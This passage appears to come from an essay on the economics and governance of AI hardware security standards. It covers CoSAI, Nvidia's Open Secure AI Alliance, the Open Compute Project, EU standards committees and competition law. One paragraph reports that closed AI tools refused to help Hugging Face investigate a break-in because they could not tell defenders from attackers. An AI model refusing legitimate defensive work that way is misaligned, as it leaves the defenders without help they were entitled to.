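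A company may gain most by letting others write the standard. Suppose a common format for reporting GPU memory errors would cost $4m to develop and would save each of ten server makers $1m. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $400,000 and ends up $600,000 better off. A company that leaves the work to the other nine gains the full $1m, as long as it can use the format for free. But if seven companies wait, the other three would each have to pay $1.33m for a benefit of $1m, so they would not develop the format.

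A single large company can break this deadlock. A cloud provider that would save $5m gains even if it develops the format alone, so the server makers can all wait for it to do the work. They risk getting a format that suits the cloud provider's equipment better than theirs. If adapting to the format costs a server maker $700,000 of the $1m it would save, waiting leaves it only $300,000 better off, and it would have done better to share the work and influence the text. Companies therefore have the most reason to take part when the details of a standard could hurt them, which is also when they have the most reason to skew it in their own favor.

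### What companies say and what they do

Blind and Mangelsdorf (2016), in *Motives to standardize*, studied why German manufacturers of electrical equipment and machinery take part in standards organisations. Using factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, they identified five motives: pursuing the company's own interests, solving technical problems, seeking knowledge, influencing regulation and getting access to markets.

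Blind and Mangelsdorf then tested how the importance of these motives varied with company characteristics such as size and research spending. They found that companies in both industries were particularly interested in regulation that suited industry, and that small companies took part to learn from the others. Companies might be expected to play down an interest in shaping the rules, so their reports of one are more believable.

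Electrical engineering is similar enough to server manufacturing for the finding to be useful, although the study did not examine whether the companies' products improved. In Europe, influencing a standard can amount to influencing the law, because legislators set general requirements and leave much of the detail to harmonised standards.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, looked for improvement in the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association had started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first the programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties.

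King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that federal law requires from American factories. Members improved no faster than the others, and by some measures more slowly. In a 2013 paper on the same programme, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. One explanation is that the programme's good reputation protected companies that had changed little.

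To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company must let outside auditors examine how it manages its effects on the environment. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski compared emissions at more than 3,000 American facilities that federal law treats as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did, even after the researchers allowed for earlier pollution and for the possibility that cleaner companies were more likely to seek certification.

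The two programmes differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that audits made the difference. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) found that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and that the plants in that group polluted less. This strongly supports Anderson's complaint about evaluators hired by the vendor.

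These findings carry over to AI hardware, with one large difference in the available data. Factories had to report their toxic releases whether or not they joined a programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Nobody collects similar figures on how well server makers protect their firmware. But the dates of security updates are often public, as they were for AMI's controller firmware. A researcher could collect these dates for a few hundred flaws and test whether members of a security group fix their products faster than other companies.

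### Who runs the Coalition for Secure AI

Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024, after working for a year to bring it together (Adkins and Venables, 2024, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*). CoSAI later published the framework for dividing responsibility between cloud providers and customers. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal joined as premier sponsors, the most expensive kind, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group*.

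By February 2026 the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations and ten premier sponsors, including Meta, which had newly joined them. OASIS's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) does not name Intel among the ten. *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles*, an announcement the Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted in 2025, does not list Intel as a premier sponsor either. Intel still took part in the work through an employee who contributed to the responsibility framework.

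Dues are a small barrier to joining. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists annual dues of $70,000 for premier sponsors, $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies, depending on how many people they employ, and $1,300 for non-profit trade associations and universities. Members probably spend more on the time of the engineers they send than on dues.

Each CoSAI sponsor can appoint one voting member to the governing board, so a start-up with nine employees has the same vote as Google. Anyone can contribute text or code without paying. The board approves official documents, controls the budget and takes advice from a technical steering committee with seats for universities, non-profit groups and governments, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. Large companies hold most of the senior posts. CoSAI's public code site lists employees of Google and Cisco as chairs of the board and employees of IBM and Anthropic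 as chairs of the technical committee.

OASIS, the standards organisation that hosts the coalition, wants the board to decide by consensus wherever possible. A formal specification needs a "Special Majority Vote", in which at least two-thirds of voting members must vote yes and no more than a quarter may vote no. On a board of 40, approval would take 27 votes in favour, and 11 votes against would block it, so a handful of chip and server makers could not stop a specification unless other members joined them.

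Specifications also come with a promise about patents. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), every company on the board gives up the right to sue anyone who follows an approved specification over patents that following it unavoidably infringes. Without this promise, a chip maker could help write a memory protection standard and then charge rivals for using it. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) is labeled "Non-Standards Track", and the patent promise does not cover it. This matters far less for a document about who does which task than it would for one about chip design.

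### What the members wanted

Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023, and Adkins and Venables say that putting any industry framework into practice requires close collaboration. The first project of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) was to extend SLSA, a method for recording how software was built, to AI models, which Google was already doing. The coalition's founding charter, CoSAI (2024), keeps Google's framework separate but allows Google to donate parts of it. The coalition's responsibility framework now includes a section on connecting it with the risk map in Google's framework.

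*Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (Santos, 2026) describes how Cisco also donated a tool, Project CodeGuard, which builds security practices into the work of AI coding agents. Omar Santos, who announced the donation, is Cisco's co-chair of the coalition's board. Such donations fit two motives equally well. The donor may want to share useful work that other companies can use for free and may help maintain, or it may want its own approach to become the common starting point. An outsider could tell the motives apart by watching what happens when another member proposes a rival method.

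Intel said it joined the coalition because its customers faced inconsistent guidance on securing AI, and standards would make new technology simpler to adopt. This reason is commercial, since a company that sells processors gains when more businesses feel safe enough to use AI. Intel also presented the coalition as part of its strategy of selling open AI systems that work with other companies' products.

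Amazon's statement seems aimed more at customers. Paul Vixie, an engineer at AWS, told Campus Technology that the company's AI infrastructure had included security and privacy features "from day one", and that AWS looked forward to developing standards with others. If Vixie is right about the infrastructure, standards based on current good practice would require little extra work from AWS and might oblige less careful competitors to catch up.

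Members also get publicity. The coalition offers to display their logos, help with announcements and let them "attract prospects" by promoting how they use its work. Its responsibility framework lists other benefits for vendors, including faster sales, lower support costs and clearer differentiation from competitors. Most of these would come from clearly documenting who does what, whether or not the vendor's firmware became any safer.

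The coalition imposes almost no obligations on members in return. When it started, Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024) described its promise as every member following the same rigorous security standards, but neither its charter nor OASIS's rules require this. A member can vote for a document and then ignore it. The server maker that gained $300,000 by joining would have had a reason to do so, because it would have lost money by adopting.

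### Two years of output

The charter called for a survey paper on each of three subjects by the end of 2024: the software supply chain, preparing defenders, and governance. The coalition later added a fourth, the design of AI agents. In its second year, CoSAI (2026) lists six main publications:

- a guide to signing models and related files, so that users can detect tampering (September 2025)
- a plan for responding to AI incidents (October 2025)
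- advice on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software (January 2026)
- a report on groups of AI agents (March 2026)
- a paper on giving agents identities and access rights (April 2026)
- the shared responsibility framework (May 2026)

This is a respectable amount of work for a group with a small budget. The guide to signing models is the most relevant to hardware suppliers, but a signature protects a model's files and would not have revealed Eclypsium's changes to weights already in memory. None of the six titles is about firmware, drivers or management controllers. The coalition could have covered them, because its charter includes the secure deployment and operation of AI systems and gives model theft as an example of a risk. The list also contains no finished OASIS standard.

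There is too little evidence to conclude that hardware companies steered the coalition away from their own products. Of the ten premier sponsors in February 2026, Nvidia is the only one whose main business is AI hardware, and most of the others sell software, cloud services or security products. Engineers also tend to write about what they know, and most customers were asking about agents. Still, the hardware companies in the group could have proposed a project on firmware, and there is no sign in the coalition's published output that any of them succeeded in doing so.

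There is also little sign that members joined to forestall legislation. The coalition started in the month the EU published its AI Act, but Google had begun preparing for it a year earlier, and the responsibility framework leaves room for new laws. A desire to learn from others, gain publicity and spread their own methods better explains the members' behaviour.

ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* reports a different concern from Peter Wood of the recruitment company Spectrum Search, who feared that large companies would write rules that suited them and that smaller rivals could not afford. The equal votes and free documents weaken this argument, but the cost of the evidence that customers should request supports it. The framework's minimum for a cloud provider includes an independent SOC 2 audit. If the audit costs $50,000, that is 5% of annual revenue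 for a company with revenue of $1m, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. This may be a reason to subsidise small companies' audits, but it is hardly a reason to drop the requirement, given what happened at chemical companies that nobody checked.

### Nvidia's alliance

Nvidia started a rival forum, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026. Its members develop security tools around open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need models they can inspect and run on their own machines. It describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during which closed AI tools refused to help investigate because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

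*NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that some well-known companies had not joined the alliance. Amazon joined a week later, and the alliance grew to more than 120 organisations, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Its listed partners include Intel, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or AMD. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their AI income from closed models, so they have less to gain from a group that promotes open ones.

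Nvidia has a commercial interest in businesses running open models themselves, because those businesses usually buy or rent Nvidia GPUs. Google and Amazon, by contrast, can run models on chips of their own design. Several members' contributions also depend on Nvidia's software. Cisco's DefenseClaw, for example, runs on top of OpenShell, Nvidia's program for restricting what an agent can do, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's Nemotron models for cyber defence.

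HPE (2026) said its membership extended its long support for open-source software and industry standards. It contributes to a system that lets AI agents and other programs prove their identity to one another. HPE also sells servers to companies that want to run models on their own premises, so it shares Nvidia's interest in open models.

The evidence of an attempt to influence legislation is much clearer for the alliance than for CoSAI. In its founding statement, the alliance warns policymakers that blanket restrictions on open frontier models would weaken defenders. This may well be right, since the Hugging Face case is a real example. But restricting open models would also reduce Nvidia's sales, and readers of the alliance's technical advice should know that it has a position on the law.

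In August the alliance proposed guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The exchange would inform those affected, look for controls that fail repeatedly and publish advice. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, invited comments on the draft.

Telling the people affected would be valuable because European law may not require a cloud provider to tell a customer that an intruder altered the customer's model. However, the draft concerns agents, and the victim of an attack through a management controller might have no agent. A voluntary scheme also receives reports only from companies that choose to send them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report by set deadlines, but it does not cover near misses, which a voluntary scheme can.

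The tools the alliance listed in August deal with identity, agent software, models, monitoring and recovery. None repairs drivers or controller firmware, although several members make both.

### Buyers who can insist

The Open Compute Project is less well known than either group but has more influence over hardware. Facebook, now Meta, founded it in 2011 to share designs for servers and data centres. The company bought enough machines to have them built to its own specifications, and publishing the designs encouraged other buyers to order the same machines and manufacturers to compete for the work. In 2014 the company said the designs had saved it $1.2 billion over three years.

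In this case, sharing costs and making products work together reinforce each other. A common design is cheaper only if many buyers use it and many factories can make it. The companies that write the specifications therefore also have a reason to adopt them, because they share in the savings.

The project's specifications are voluntary until a customer such as Meta, Microsoft or Google writes them into a purchase contract. The hypothetical server maker could justify adoption for any customer worth more than $1m of profit a year. Large cloud providers are worth far more than that to most of their suppliers, so Microsoft's and Google's reported plan to require Caliptra, the open root of trust, could make this free design compulsory in practice.

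The project also runs a programme for reviewing firmware security, called S.A.F.E. as well. A device maker hires a reviewer from an approved list to examine its firmware, and the reviewer publishes a short report. Buyers can then rely on one review instead of each demanding their own. The maker still pays the reviewer, as with the audits that Anderson criticised, but it must choose from the approved list, and outsiders can check the published report.

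| | Coalition for Secure AI | Open Secure AI Alliance | Open Compute Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2024, by Google and 13 others | 2026, by Nvidia and partners | 2011, by Facebook |
| Main output | Guidance, some tools | Software tools, draft guidelines on incidents | Hardware designs and specifications |
| Covers firmware | Not in its main publications | Not in its first tools | Yes |
| What could make a supplier comply | A customer's contract | A customer's contract | A large buyer's contract, with orders at stake |

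Buyers have the most influence over parts that several companies make, such as network cards and controllers, and much less over Nvidia's scarce GPUs. Nvidia also takes part in the project, and in 2024 it contributed designs from its GB200 rack, which encourages other companies to build equipment that fits Nvidia's.

Cloud providers buy hardware to meet their own needs, not their tenants'. Better controller firmware protects both, but a provider has less reason to insist on features that protect tenants from the provider itself, or that reduce losses for which its contracts cap its liability. A health insurer that uses Microsoft's cloud benefits from what Microsoft demands of its suppliers but has no say in those demands.

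### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Critics call it capture when suppliers dominate the writing of a rule that binds them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made this charge in *Bias Baked In* (2025) against JTC 21, the European committee responsible for the harmonised standards under the AI Act. The group counted 55% of the committee's 143 members as representatives of companies or consultancies and 9% as representatives of civil society groups. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies.

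These proportions matter because a weak harmonised standard would weaken the law without any vote in the European Parliament. But they count members without measuring influence, so a quiet member counts as much as one who drafts a whole chapter. They also put small European software firms in the same category as Microsoft, although their interests often conflict.

Companies have some of the expertise that hardware standards need, which is the usual argument for including them. Nvidia's engineers know how a GPU separates one tenant's memory from another's, and a committee without them might demand something impossible or miss a cheap solution. But university researchers discovered GPUHammer and TEE.fail, and independent security companies found the flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit and AMI's firmware. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a product's security therefore exists outside the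 company that makes it, though security companies also have their own products to sell.

Technical expertise also justifies a smaller role in setting standards than companies sometimes claim. An engineer can tell a committee how much error-correcting memory slows a model, but whether tenants' safety is worth that slowdown is a value judgment, and the engineer's employer has money at stake in it. A committee could get its facts from suppliers and let a group in which customers and public bodies hold a majority set the level of protection.

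European rules partly limit companies' control over standards. National standards bodies, not individual companies, vote on the final text of standards from CEN and CENELEC, the organisations behind JTC 21. At ETSI, where companies can vote directly, a 2022 EU regulation reserved the main decisions on Commission-requested standards for representatives of the national bodies. The Commission must also check that a harmonised standard meets its request before citing it. These rules don't help if the national delegations consist mainly of people from the same companies, which can happen because few charities can pay an expert to attend meetings for three years.

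### What competition law allows

Rivals that meet to discuss their products risk breaking competition law. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standards agreement will normally be safe if anyone affected may take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. CoSAI's rules largely meet these conditions. The requirement that compliance be voluntary also helps explain why industry groups ask so little of their members. An agreement that obliged all members to follow one security standard would not be automatically illegal, but they might have to justify it to a regulator.

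Competition law forbids companies to agree to hold back improvements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Chip makers would also risk fines if they agreed to leave memory isolation out of their next generation so that none of them had to pay for it. Having discussed it in a standards committee would not be a defense.

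American courts have punished companies for manipulating a vote on a standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the proposal to allow plastic by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled by law. The Supreme Court upheld the outcome in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) even though the steel makers had mostly followed the association's written rules, so hardware companies cannot assume that following such rules will protect them.

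The US Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The SAFE guidelines should fall within that policy as long as members don't also exchange prices or product plans.

Joint demands by buyers are harder to judge. AI developers that want chips with strong memory isolation would have more influence if they negotiated together, but a joint refusal to buy could look like a boycott. Under the Commission's guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern when the buyers' combined share is no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Together, the largest cloud providers and AI developers would exceed that threshold, so an agreement between them would draw scrutiny, though it would not automatically be unlawful. They can reduce the risk by developing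 the specification in an open group and then deciding separately whether to require it.
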